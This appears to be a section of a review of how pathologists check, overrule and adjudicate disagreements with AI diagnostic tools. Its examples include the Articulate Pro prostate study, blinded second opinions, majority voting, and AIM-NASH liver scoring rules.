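Explanations are supposed to let a pathologist check the AI's reasoning. Gu and colleagues offered four kinds for each mark: a heat map, a confidence score, the likely type of mitosis and a set of similar examples. Participants had to click to see them, and on average did so for only 14.5% of the marks. Fourteen of the 29 never opened one, and those who did looked for about four seconds. Explanations opened so rarely cannot have done much to improve reliance, and the study had no comparison group without them.

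People may also read explanations selectively. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which clinicians decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The clinicians used the AI's explanations to justify their initial decisions but did not change their minds when the explanations contradicted them. Pathologists could read heat maps the same way. A pathologist who already suspects cancer may treat a red patch as support, while one who thinks the tissue is benign may dismiss it as a known fault of the tool.

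#### A required written reason

Having to write down a reason should make a pathologist think twice before dismissing an alert, but no experiment in pathology seems to have compared decisions with and without this requirement. In the PD-L1 study, pathologists were asked to explain their decision only when they changed their score. In 11 readings, for example, they reported that they had wrongly counted staining inside tumour cells, which made the score too high. The study does not give equivalent reasons for the six scores they kept.

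Most alert systems would probably ask for a reason only when the pathologist overrules the AI. Pathologists could then accept the AI's advice with one click but would have to write a paragraph to reject it. This could make them less likely to reject correct advice, but also more likely to accept wrong advice. It would be fairer to ask for a short reason whenever the pathologist's initial answer differs from the AI's, whichever answer the pathologist then chooses.

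#### Training on known errors

Laboratories could replace each pathologist's private impression of a tool with a shared list of its typical mistakes. Procter and colleagues suggest something similar, with users adding to a common record as they gain experience. The list would also need to include alerts that looked false but turned out to be right, so that pathologists don't learn only which alerts to ignore.

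*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) proposes that pathologists keep ordering stains as usual at first and compare the AI's predictions with the results. This would give them feedback independent of their own opinion, but only on the slides they chose to stain. The proposal is untested. Another approach, general education about AI, improved accuracy only slightly in the studies outside pathology that Gu and colleagues cite.

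#### Combining several pathologists

Majority voting was the only measure here that reduced both errors. Gu and colleagues combined the answers of three randomly chosen participants who had each worked with the AI, and kept every mitosis that at least two had marked. The groups refused correct advice about 15% of the time, compared with 22% for individuals, and accepted wrong advice about 4% of the time, compared with 26%. Voting works because different people tend to make different mistakes, so it would help less with errors that most pathologists share. It also requires three pathologists instead of one. The researchers calculated the votes afterwards, so the study does not show what would happen if the three discussed the case.

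### Keeping the skill to overrule

All of these measures assume that the pathologist can recognise when the AI is wrong. In the HER2 study by Shamshoian et al., pathologists who scored better without AI also made better overrides, so those who lose skill through relying on AI (deskilling) would probably also become worse at overruling it.

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop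 of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled after AI was introduced, so heavier workloads could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse but would have the same effect on patients examined without AI.

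Pathology seems to have no comparable study. The mitosis and tumour-cell experiments both tested people first without AI and then with it, so they cannot show whether unaided performance later declined. Researchers could test this by adding a final round without AI after months of routine AI use, and a control group that had never used it.

Existing studies may also give too hopeful a picture of the future. More than half of the participants in the tumour-cell experiment had over 15 years' experience, so they learned to read slides long before AI tools were available, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists tended to rely less on the AI. Today's trainees may not get the same practice. One pathologist told Rouncefield and colleagues that trainees describe every feature they see, while experts go straight to the ones that matter. If software marks the important features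 from the start, trainees might not learn to find them or to recognise what is safe to ignore.

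## How disagreements are adjudicated and escalated

A pathologist who disagrees with an AI tool can make a decision and sign the report. Adjudication adds a step, such as a further test or a review by another pathologist or a panel. Articulate Pro, the English study of Paige Prostate at hospitals in Oxford, Bristol and Coventry, is one of the few projects to have described in detail how it adjudicated disagreements on live cases. According to the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, the Department of Health and Social Care funded the study. Paige helped to design it but did not analyse the data.

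### The Articulate Pro protocol

In the second-read phase, the pathologist worked through the case as usual, including any immunohistochemistry (IHC), deeper cuts or second opinions, and locked a report in the study's database before opening the AI output. The output showed the suspicious slides, a Gleason score and coloured overlays for each Gleason pattern. If it differed from the locked report in certain ways, the protocol required adjudication before sign-out.

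The protocol compared whole cases, not single slides. A diagnostic discrepancy was a difference that would move the case from benign to cancer or atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), or the other way, if the AI was right. A grading discrepancy was a difference between the highest Grade Group from the AI and the highest from the pathologist, counting only tissue that the pathologist considered definitely malignant. Some invented cases show how these rules work:

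| Locked report | AI output | Adjudication required? |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | One slide suspicious | Yes |
| ASAP | Nothing suspicious | Yes |
| Cancer, Group 2 | Cancer, Group 3 | Yes |
| Cancer, Group 4 | Cancer, Group 5 | No |
| Cancer in one core, Group 2 | The same, plus a suspicious spot in a core reported as benign | No |
| Cancer in one core, Group 1 | The same, plus Group 4 in a core reported as benign | No |

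Browning and colleagues exempted 18 cases that differed only between Groups 4 and 5, because that difference rarely affects the choice of treatment. They accept that it could matter for a patient's long-term outlook, which the study did not follow. The College of American Pathologists' guideline *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) supports the same approach more generally. Where pathologists agree poorly on grades, it advises them to use published criteria, often with fewer steps, that focus on the cut points that matter for care.

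The exemption in the last row of the table is more worrying. If the pathologist found a low-grade tumour in one core but missed a high-grade one in another, the AI's flag would not count as a diagnostic discrepancy, because the pathologist had already diagnosed the case as malignant. It would not count as a grading discrepancy either, because the pathologist thought the second core was benign. The protocol let the pathologist who had missed the tumour decide whether to adjudicate the case.

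When adjudication was required, the reporting pathologist chose either to use IHC or to get an opinion from another pathologist, who could see both the first diagnosis and the AI output. The reporting pathologist then signed out the final report.

Each of the two hospitals that completed this phase also had a Discrepancy Board, made up of a pathologist plus a urologist, an oncologist or both. The Boards compared the locked report with the final one and judged whether the difference could have changed the patient's care, not who was right. This method cannot detect harm from an adjudication that wrongly left the report unchanged, because the two versions are then the same.

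### How much adjudication changed, and what it cost

Of the 386 cases in this phase, 142 (37%) went to required adjudication, and pathologists voluntarily sent another 16. Four cases that met the definition of a grading discrepancy were never adjudicated, and it is unclear why. The final report differed from the locked one in 21 cases (5.4%), and the Boards judged that the change might have affected care in five (1.3% of all cases). At those rates, a hospital with 1,000 prostate cases a year would have about 370 required adjudications, 54 changed reports, and 13 changes that might affect care.

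Two of the five important changes revised a benign diagnosis. One diagnosis became Grade Group 1 cancer, and the patient went on active surveillance. The other became ASAP, which lowered the threshold for a repeat biopsy if the patient's PSA rose. The remaining three changes were to the tumour's grade. One man's tumour was regraded from Group 3 to Group 2, which gave him the option of active surveillance, but he chose radical treatment. Another man lost that option when his tumour was regraded from Group 2 to Group 3. The third man's tumour was regraded from Group 3 to Group 4, which made treatment more likely than watchful waiting.

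Pathologists rarely changed their minds about whether a case was benign. The study's figures imply 35 such disagreements, 24 in which only the AI flagged the case as suspicious and 11 in which only the pathologist did. The final diagnosis matched the AI's result in two. Most of the required adjudications must therefore have been about grade. The AI and the pathologist gave different Grade Groups in 114 of 281 malignant cases, and 26 of these differed by more than one group. Kappa was 0.51 at one hospital and 0.38 at the other.

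Some of the grade changes might have happened without AI. The pathologists all specialized in urological pathology, but when they graded a common set of cases before the study, their kappa was only 0.63. A second specialist would therefore have changed some grades even in randomly chosen cases. The study had no comparison group of such cases, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of asking a colleague. In one of the 21 changed cases, the pathologist and the AI had both given Group 4, and the second pathologist changed it to Group 3.

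Adjudication on this scale adds a lot of work. At one of the hospitals, 8.3% of cases had a second opinion before AI, while 36% later went to required adjudication, although IHC alone settled some of those. The third hospital, which stopped this phase after 11 cases, was also the smallest, with about 400 prostate biopsies a year compared with 1,000 and 1,200 at the others. Some of the extra work was the study's detailed data entry, so a laboratory with less paperwork might have a lighter workload.

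The study's final phase, in which pathologists could see the AI output throughout, did not require adjudication. At least two of the hospitals are adopting AI for routine use. If these hospitals work as they did in that phase, a pathologist who disagrees with the AI will decide alone unless he or she chooses to ask for help.

### When neither grade stands

Of the 21 changes, 19 were to the grade. It would be natural to assume that the AI was right in these cases and the pathologist wrong. In fact, the final grade appears to match the AI's in only nine of them. In the other ten, it matches neither the AI's grade nor the pathologist's original one:

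| Final grade | Cases | Example: pathologist, AI, final |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the AI's | 9 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Between the two | 4 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Beyond the AI's, in the same direction | 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Further from the AI's than the original | 2 | 3, 4, 2 |
| Different from a grade on which both agreed | 1 | 4, 4, 3 |

The AI predicted the direction of a grade change better than it predicted the final grade. Its grade differed from the pathologist's in 18 of these cases. The final grade moved in the direction of the AI's grade in 16 of them, but matched it exactly in only nine.

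A laboratory that recorded each adjudication as a win for either the AI or the pathologist could not classify the ten cases. Counting them as AI errors would hide seven in which the AI had correctly suggested that the grade was too high or too low, judged by the final report. Counting every changed report as an AI success would include two in which the final grade was further from the AI's grade than the original had been. Recording all the grades and measuring how far each was from the final grade would be better. The AI's grade and the pathologist's original grade were each within one group of the final grade in 16 of the 19 cases.

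These 19 cases are also a small, selected part of the total. The original report stood in 137 of the 158 adjudications, but this doesn't prove that the AI was wrong each time. The pathologists settled on the final grades after seeing the AI's, and no stain can confirm a Gleason grade. The study did not use an expert panel because it would have delayed reports.

In the case with the locked grade of Group 5, the AI and the second pathologist both gave Group 4, but the final report gave Group 3. The published table may contain an error, or the reporting pathologist may have looked again and reached a third opinion. Differences between Groups 4 and 5 were exempt from required adjudication, so the pathologist must have sent the case voluntarily. If the table is correct, the exemption has a weakness, because it depends on the right grade being one of the two in dispute.

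### A doubtful focus left for the AI

In the case whose diagnosis changed from benign to Grade Group 1 cancer, the pathologist had put off ordering IHC for a doubtful focus because the AI output was coming, as described earlier. Once the AI had flagged the focus, the protocol required adjudication. A combined stain for p63, which marks basal cells, and AMACR, which is common in prostate cancer, then supported a diagnosis of cancer.

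The protocol worked as intended, but the case shows how expecting a safety check can create the disagreement that the check then resolves. If the AI had not flagged the focus, the locked report and the AI output would both have been benign, and the protocol would not have required a stain. The pathologist had in effect made the stain depend on the AI's output.

To prevent this, a laboratory could ask pathologists to list any doubtful areas in the locked report and to order the tests they would want without AI. The protocol already called for them to complete their usual tests before locking the report, but it could not ensure that they treated that report as final.

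Other pathologists may have become more cautious. At one hospital, pathologists diagnosed ASAP in 9.2% of second-read cases, compared with 5.9% before AI and 3.9% once they could see its output throughout. Browning and colleagues suggest that some may have looked harder, or overthought their cases, to avoid having the AI's output show they were wrong. They also note that the differences may be random.

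### Whether the second pathologist should know both opinions

Browning and colleagues did not blind the second pathologist because they wanted the process to resemble ordinary practice. A pathologist who wants a second opinion usually asks a specific question, such as whether a borderline tumour is 3+4 or 4+3, or points out a particular group of glands. This saves time and ensures that both pathologists look at the same tissue, but it may also bias the second opinion towards the first.

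In a randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), Joann Elmore and colleagues tested whether seeing an earlier diagnosis influences a pathologist's own. Specialists in skin pathology each read images of 18 biopsies of pigmented skin lesions without an earlier diagnosis, then read the same images more than a year later with a diagnosis from another experienced specialist. Healio (2022) reports that 149 pathologists took part and made 5,322 interpretations.

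Knowing the earlier diagnosis swayed dermatopathologists towards both more severe and less severe diagnoses. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports that it led some to abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, and that the results were similar among pathologists who had said such information did not influence them at all. Most participants preferred to know the first diagnosis, but Elmore and colleagues recommend blinding when the aim is an independent opinion.

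The trial used diagnoses from people, and a pathologist might give less weight to one from software. But the second pathologist in Articulate Pro saw a colleague's opinion as well as the AI's, and the colleague's influence could help explain why so many of the original reports stood.

#### The Yale study

In *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, Perincheri, Levi and colleagues (2021) used blinded and unblinded review in sequence. They ran Paige Prostate on 1,876 prostate cores from 118 patients at Yale and found 80 for which its result differed from the signed-out diagnosis. Two specialists then read the disputed cores independently, without knowing the original diagnosis or the AI's result. The researchers mixed in 30 randomly chosen cores so that the specialists could not assume every slide was in dispute.

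The AI flagged 34 cores that the original pathologists had not called cancer or atypical. Two had no prostate glands. In 16 of the other 32, at least one of two blinded specialists saw atypical glands. The specialists then reviewed the remaining 16 with the area flagged by the AI marked on the image, and at least one saw atypical glands in six more.

The paper's discussion says that this happened in "about a half" of the images, but six of 16 is 38%. Either way, it is a large change for the same two people looking at the same slides. It also raised the share of the AI's flags that counted as correct, from 96.6% after the blinded review to 97.9% after the unblinded one. The paper's summary gives the higher figure.

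The marks may have improved the specialists' readings. Most of the suspicious areas in the 32 cores were under 0.2 mm across, and a blinded reader could easily miss one. The marks may also have led the specialists to see atypia in harmless glands. Atypia is a vague category, so a reading could easily change. The study cannot separate these effects, because it did not check the six cores with stains or put false marks on other benign slides for comparison.

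#### When blinding helps

Suppose a pathologist and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the pathologist is right in 60 of them. A blinded second pathologist who is right 80% of the time will settle 80 correctly. If the second pathologist instead knows the first's opinion and defers to it in a random half of the cases, they will settle 70 correctly, including 30 of the 50 in which they defer and 40 of the 50 in which they judge for themselves.

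But if the dispute is about a few glands, the blinded pathologist may never find them. If this lowered their accuracy to 50%, they would settle only 50 cases correctly. The unblinded pathologist, who knows where to look, would do better even while deferring half of the time.

Blinding is therefore likely to be most useful for grades, where the whole tumour is in view. For a tiny focus, the laboratory could mark the spot without saying who marked it or why. For a borderline grade, it could ask whether the tumour is 3+4 or 4+3 without saying which answer came from the AI. That would keep most of the practical benefit that Browning and colleagues wanted.

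Some studies hide the source of a diagnosis from adjudicators. In the scanner validation described in *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, two adjudicators separately compared readers' diagnoses with the original ones, without knowing whether the reader had used a microscope or a screen. These adjudicators compared written diagnoses, whereas a second pathologist who opens the slide in ordinary software may see the AI's overlay unless the laboratory turns it off.

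### Other ways to settle a disagreement

#### Checking the tissue first

Some disagreements disappear once the AI and the pathologist have the same evidence. In the Yale study, the AI failed to flag 46 cores that the original pathologists had called cancer or atypical. For 16 of them, the scan was unreadable, usually because it was out of focus. For another 19, the abnormal tissue was not on the scanned section, because the laboratory had cut several sections from each core and scanned only one for the study. Only the remaining 11 were differences of interpretation. It makes sense to check the scan and the other sections before consulting a colleague.

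Five of those 11 were cancers that the AI had missed. The two blinded specialists, who saw only the scanned section, also missed two of the five. One of these was easier to see on deeper sections, and IHC had confirmed the other. In both cases, a vote among the original pathologist, the AI and the two specialists would have gone three to one for the wrong answer. If a test can settle the diagnosis, its result should count for more than a majority vote.

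Tests take time, however. In CAP Today's *Working out AI validation and implementation*, a breast pathologist says her laboratory stops taking stain orders in the late morning, and missing the deadline can delay a high-priority case by a day. Her hospital runs its AI overnight and sorts the slides by likelihood of cancer, so pathologists can read the suspicious ones early enough to order stains the same day.

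#### A third reader

If two readers disagree, a laboratory can ask a third to break the tie. In their study of second opinions on skin biopsies, Kerr et al. describe this as common in practice. When the question has two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, a third reader always produces a majority.

With five Grade Groups, there may be no majority. In eight of Articulate Pro's 19 grade changes, the pathologist, the AI and the second pathologist each gave a different grade. Taking the middle grade would always give an answer, but it would have matched the final grade in only four of those eight cases. In two other cases, two of the three had given Group 4, but the final grade was Group 3.

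Whether the AI should have a vote is also debatable. If it does, one pathologist who agrees with it can outvote the colleague responsible for the report. If it does not, a majority requires two more people instead of one when the pathologist and the AI disagree.

#### A consensus meeting

In a consensus meeting, pathologists can explain what they see and change their minds. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of such a meeting in Wales. Pathologists reported 848 stomach biopsy cases without AI, and the researchers then compared their reports with the output of an Ibex tool. At least two experts discussed each disagreement, knowing both the original report and the AI output, and ordered immunohistochemistry (IHC) where it would help.

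Review confirmed eight lesions that the first pathologist had missed. The most serious was a cancer that had been reported as a benign ulcer, and immunohistochemistry confirmed the cancer. The other seven were small areas of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that raises the risk of cancer.

The experts clearly did not just approve whatever the AI flagged. According to the study, the AI raised 24 suspicions of cancer that were not in the original reports, and the experts upheld one. For intestinal metaplasia, they upheld seven of 18. But the experts were not blinded, and several of the researchers worked for Ibex. The experts also reviewed only disagreements, so the study would have missed any lesions that both the pathologist and the AI overlooked.

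In a meeting, a senior pathologist may persuade the group even when they are wrong. The Delphi method, which Gu and colleagues describe in their review of group decisions, is meant to reduce the influence of seniority. Each member answers anonymously, reads a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own in private. The group can repeat this several times. The method would be slow for a routine biopsy but might suit the few cases that remain in dispute after a second opinion.

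#### Referral to a specialist

In Articulate Pro, the reporting pathologist and the second pathologist were both specialists. In many hospitals, a general pathologist reports prostate biopsies, and the obvious next step after a disagreement with the AI tool is to ask someone with more prostate experience. Digital slides make this easier because nobody has to post the glass slides.

Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, in *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an early example of second opinions that did not involve AI. A transplant centre in Palermo sent images of 78 cases to specialists in Pittsburgh, who disagreed with the first pathologist in 11 cases. Three of the disagreements were clinically significant.

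A specialist is a better judge of rare tumours and unusual growth patterns but may not help with a borderline grade. The kappa of 0.63 among Articulate Pro's pathologists suggests that the grade would still depend on which specialist the hospital asked.

#### A majority vote

Gu and colleagues' experiment on dividing cells found that votes of three reduced both kinds of mistaken reliance on AI. The effect on accuracy was less impressive. Precision is the share of marked cells that really were dividing, and recall is the share of dividing cells that the participants marked. The 48 images contained 88 dividing cells, so the averages translate roughly into these counts:

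| | Precision | Recall | Dividing cells found (of 88) | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One participant with AI | 0.824 | 0.817 | 72 | 15 |
| Vote of three, each with AI | 0.902 | 0.843 | 74 | 8 |
| AI alone | 0.961 | 0.841 | 74 | 3 |

Voting roughly halved the number of false marks, but this reduction was not statistically significant for groups of three. The AI alone was still more precise than the vote and found about as many dividing cells. For this narrow task, accepting the AI's marks would have been more accurate than having three people review them. Skipping review would not be safe with a tool that performs less well on a new hospital's slides.

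Precision rose slightly with larger groups, to 0.924 with five voters and 0.934 with seven, but did not improve further with nine. These differences from a single participant were statistically significant, but the test probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The researchers simulated the votes by drawing 100 random groups of each size from the same 29 participants, so many groups shared members and were not independent.

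Voting also takes a lot of pathologists' time. Each participant took about 23 minutes to read the images with AI, so a vote of three would take over an hour in total, not counting the work of organising it. Gu and colleagues suggest using groups of three when both the AI's and the pathologists' confidence is high, and adding people when the AI's confidence is low or the case is a type that people often get wrong.

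### Written rules for escalation

A hospital can combine these methods into an escalation protocol that sets when a disagreement moves to the next person and who makes the final decision. No hospital seems to have published one in 2025 or 2026 for disagreements with AI. Some may have internal rules, but the closest public documents are general guidelines and research protocols such as Articulate Pro's.

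The College of American Pathologists and the Association of Directors of Anatomic and Subspecialty Pathology published their guideline in May 2026. The guideline recommends that laboratories have documented procedures for reviewing cases and review them before sign-out where possible, so that patients don't start treatment based on a diagnosis that the review then changes. The ideal reviewer is independent, has at least as much expertise as the first pathologist and works in a "psychologically safe environment". For areas of poor agreement, the guideline suggests consensus conferences and shared sets of practice slides.

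The guideline panel asked whether AI reduces diagnostic errors, but none of its six final statements mentions AI. The teaching slides don't specify whether an independent reviewer should be blinded. Silberman and colleagues call for a qualified pathologist to oversee every clinical use of AI, but their key recommendations mainly concern validating the tools and showing that they benefit patients.

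The lack of detail may be deliberate, because laboratories differ. In the College of American Pathologists' *PATH News Network Daily Edition*, Suzanne Dintzis, who chaired the guideline panel, says institutions vary in how they handle diagnostic disagreements. One of the Articulate Pro hospitals already had a second pathologist re-report every prostate case, so it had a reviewer available for any dispute. A small laboratory with one urological pathologist would have to send disputed cases elsewhere.

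In the guideline's supplement, Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026) warn that review can delay reports, add to workloads and cause tension between colleagues. A junior pathologist may be reluctant to escalate a case when the AI disagrees with a senior colleague. A written rule that triggers review when a disagreement is past a set size would help, because nobody would have to accuse a colleague of a mistake.

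Such a rule would also have to cover disputes that the second opinion does not settle. Articulate Pro's published protocol specifies when to seek another opinion but not what to do if the reporting pathologist rejects it. The reporting pathologist could then sign out a grade that neither the AI nor the colleague supports, as may have happened in the case that ended as Group 3. A hospital could instead require a third opinion whenever the two pathologists still disagree and the difference would change the patient's treatment.

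## AI scores and predictions that are hard to check by eye

Pathologists have less to examine when an AI tool produces a score or prediction than when it marks a gland. They can settle a dispute over a marked gland because they can all examine it, and a stain can often show who was right.

| AI output | What the pathologist can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A marked focus | The glands at that spot | Whether the AI missed something elsewhere |
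| A cell count | A sample of the marked cells | The total, since nobody will recount thousands of cells |
| A stain score near a treatment cut-off | How strongly cells stain, and roughly how many | Which side of the cut-off the tumour is on |
| A molecular change predicted from an H&E slide | Whether the slide has enough tumour | The prediction, until a laboratory test confirms or refutes it |
| A forecast of outcome | Whether the software had the right slide and patient data | Whether the forecast was right for this patient |

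### AIM-NASH: when a pathologist may reject a liver score

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH), fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Drug trials use biopsies to decide who can enrol and whether treatment worked. Pathologists score fat and inflammation from 0 to 3 each, and ballooning (the swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2. The three scores add up to an activity score of 0 to 8. Pathologists stage scarring, or fibrosis, separately from 0 to 4.

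PathAI's AIM-NASH, now called AIM-MASH AI Assist because the disease was renamed, produces all four scores (PathAI, 2025). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assessed the tool, and its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how the tool works in a trial. The pathologist sees the scanned slides, the four scores and coloured overlays that mark each feature and can be switched off. The pathologist decides whether the sample is good enough and whether it shows any other disease, then accepts or rejects each score.

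A one-point difference counts as acceptance, and the AI's score appears to stand. A two-point difference counts as rejection, and the slide goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's score is final.

This rule makes some scores impossible to reject on their merits. If the AI gives ballooning a 1, no pathologist's score can differ by two points, because the scale runs from 0 to 2. In one validation set, the expert panel gave about half the slides a ballooning score of 1.

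One-point differences can also add up. Trials commonly require an activity score of at least 4, with at least one point for each feature. Here is an invented case:

| | AI | Pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 2 | 1 |
| Inflammation | 2 | 1 |
| Ballooning | 1 | 0 |
| Activity score | 5 | 2 |

The pathologist would have excluded this patient, but the workflow treats all three scores as accepted. The problem is similar for fibrosis. Trials often count a one-stage improvement as a success, so the rule ignores differences as large as the effect the trial is meant to measure.

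There is a good reason not to let pathologists overrule the AI over a one-point difference, though. Pairs of unaided pathologists agreed on the inflammation score only 45% of the time, and on the ballooning score 56% of the time. PathAI trained the scoring model on ten pathologists' scores, and the model estimated and removed each one's tendency to score high or low. A one-point objection may reflect only such a tendency, and if every pathologist could act on theirs, the old variation would return. PathAI's *More Signal, Less Noise* presents it as an advantage that the tool "anchors" pathologists to a consistent definition. Even when the AI's score is wrong, a consistent error may be better for a trial than an inconsistent one, provided it affects the drug and placebo groups equally.

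#### How often pathologists disagreed

The main validation study used 1,501 biopsies from three trials. The pathologist and the AI differed by one point in 15–22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in 0.27% (fat) to 1.83% (fibrosis). A one-point difference counts as accepting the AI's score and a two-point difference counts as rejecting it, so 1,000 biopsies would include 150 to 220 accepted disagreements per feature and about 3 to 18 rejections. A trial that reported only its rejections would leave out most of the disagreements.

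The study also compared scores with those of an expert panel, in which two pathologists read each case and a third broke ties. These kappas are linearly weighted, so a two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | AI alone | Pathologist reviewing the AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
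| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The AI agreed with the panel clearly better than single pathologists did on inflammation and ballooning, and about as well as they did on the other two features. Human review barely improved the AI's accuracy, but this does not show that the reviewers' objections were wrong, because the review rule discards nearly all of them. PathAI or a trial sponsor could check whether the one-point objections were right by comparing them with the panel's scores. The kappas also don't measure how well reviewers catch unusable samples and other liver diseases, which is the other part of their job.

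Agreement between reviewers is even less informative, because the workflow records the same score for two reviewers even if one would have scored the slide a point above the AI and the other a point below. When several pathologists used the tool on the same 79 slides, their pairwise kappas were 0.906 or higher for every feature, compared with −0.047 to 0.735 for unaided readers.

Many trials accept only fibrosis stages 2 and 3, and some of the AI's errors fall at the edge of that range. AIM-NASH was better than unaided pathologists at recognising these stages, by 9.3 percentage points, but worse at ruling them out, by 8.6 points. It would therefore admit more eligible patients, but also more ineligible ones. If the AI scores a stage 1 biopsy as stage 2, a pathologist who notices the error can't reject the score, because the difference is only one point.

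The overlays don't fully solve this, because experts disagree about what counts as ballooning. Three liver specialists examined 160 small image frames and found ballooning in 44%, 58% and 69% of them. A pathologist can see which cells the software marked as ballooned but has no agreed standard for judging them. In the validation study, reviewers rated the overlays useful or very useful only about 35–44% of the time.

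#### What the regulators allowed

In February 2025, EMA's human medicines committee adopted an opinion qualifying AIM-NASH as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and 3 MASH trials, for enrolling patients and measuring outcomes. The opinion covers only the current, locked version of the software and only slides scanned on the Aperio AT2. In December 2025, FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH as the agency's first AI drug development tool, also for MASH trials. Neither decision covers diagnosing patients in ordinary care.

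FDA describes pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts a pathologist who disagrees by one point as having accepted the AI score. EMA leaves each trial's protocol to specify what happens after a pathologist rejects a score. It also advises drug developers to check whether a drug's effect differs between slides scored mainly by AI and slides scored by people after the AI score was rejected.

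The scoring method can decide whether a trial succeeds. According to PathAI, the phase 2 trial WAYFIND missed its main goal with manual scoring but would have met it with the AI-assisted workflow. In EMA's case studies, AI scoring without pathologist review made some drug effects clearer and others smaller, so it doesn't seem to favour drugs systematically. But a developer that could choose the method after seeing both results would be tempted to pick the more favourable one, so the protocol should fix the method in advance.

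### HER2 and PD-L1 scores near a treatment cut-off

Stain scores used to choose cancer drugs raise the same problem in ordinary care. Pathologists score HER2 in breast cancer as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. A 3+ tumour qualifies for drugs that block HER2, and a 2+ tumour normally goes to a gene test that decides whether it qualifies. The difference between 0 and 1+ used not to affect treatment, but a newer drug also works in some tumours with little HER2. The gene test can't separate 0 from 1+, because it detects extra copies of the HER2 gene and these tumours usually have none. The choice of reference experts therefore matters a great deal, as it did in the HER2 study by Shamshoian et al.

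PD-L1 is a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. In lung cancer, doctors often choose immunotherapy according to whether at least 1% or at least 50% of tumour cells carry it. In the angiosarcoma study described earlier, pathologists looked again when their score differed from the AI's by more than 10 percentage points. In lung cancer, that rule would miss important disagreements. Scores of 0% from the pathologist and 8% from the AI fall on opposite sides of the 1% cut-off but would not trigger a review. Scores of 70% and 90% would trigger one, although both lead to the same treatment. It would be better to review a case whenever the two scores fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

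Counting more cells reduces sampling error but doesn't correct misclassification. If exactly 1% of a tumour's cells are positive, a pathologist who examines 100 random cells will find no positive cells 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Software that counts 10,000 cells has almost no such error. But if it wrongly marks 1% of negative cells as positive, it will put a completely negative tumour at the 1% cut-off.

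When the score is near 1%, a pathologist can catch this second error by checking all of the roughly 100 marked cells. Near 50%, there are about 5,000, so the pathologist has to sample. Suppose the AI reports 50% and the pathologist finds that 10 of 100 randomly chosen marked cells are really negative. If the AI missed no positive cells, the true figure is about 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 47%. Testing that assumption would also require sampling the unmarked cells. This takes longer than judging the slide at a glance, but it gives the pathologist a reason to overrule the score, and a colleague could check that reason.

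### Predictions with no visible counterpart

Microsatellite instability is a build-up of small errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, caused by faulty DNA repair. Tumours with this instability often respond to immunotherapy, and some of the patients have an inherited cancer risk. Software can predict it from an H&E slide. Pathologists can look for visible hints, such as many immune cells within a colon tumour, but some unstable tumours lack them and some stable tumours have them. A pathologist who sees no hints therefore has only weak grounds for overruling a prediction of instability.

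A pathologist has good reason to doubt the AI's prediction if the slide contains too little tumour or the software was not trained on that type of cancer. The strongest reason is a contradictory result from a confirmatory test, either IHC for the DNA repair proteins or a direct test of the DNA. The test result should normally take precedence, but a confident prediction that contradicts it could still be a reason to repeat the test, since tissue handling can spoil a stain.

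A laboratory might also use such a tool to choose which tumours to test. Suppose 150 of 1,000 colon cancers are unstable, and the software has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity. It would clear about 432 tumours and send 568 for testing. Seven or eight of the cleared tumours would be unstable, and a pathologist looking at the slides would probably not object. As with triage, the laboratory would have to test a random sample of cleared tumours to estimate how many unstable ones the software was missing.

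Other molecular predictions are too weak to replace a test. Patel and colleagues cite early work on kidney cancer that predicted mutations in the von Hippel–Lindau pathway from H&E slides, with an area under the curve of 0.75–0.85. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen tumour with the mutation scores higher than one without it, so the software would rank 15–25% of such pairs in the wrong order.

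#### Forecasts of outcome

No test can confirm a prediction on the day of the report. ArteraAI Prostate, for example, combines biopsy images with clinical data to estimate the risk that a man's prostate cancer will spread. If the estimate is 10% and the cancer spreads, the estimate may still have been sound, because it implied that the cancer would spread in one in ten such men. Treatment makes predictions even harder to check, since a high estimate may lead to treatment that prevents the spread.

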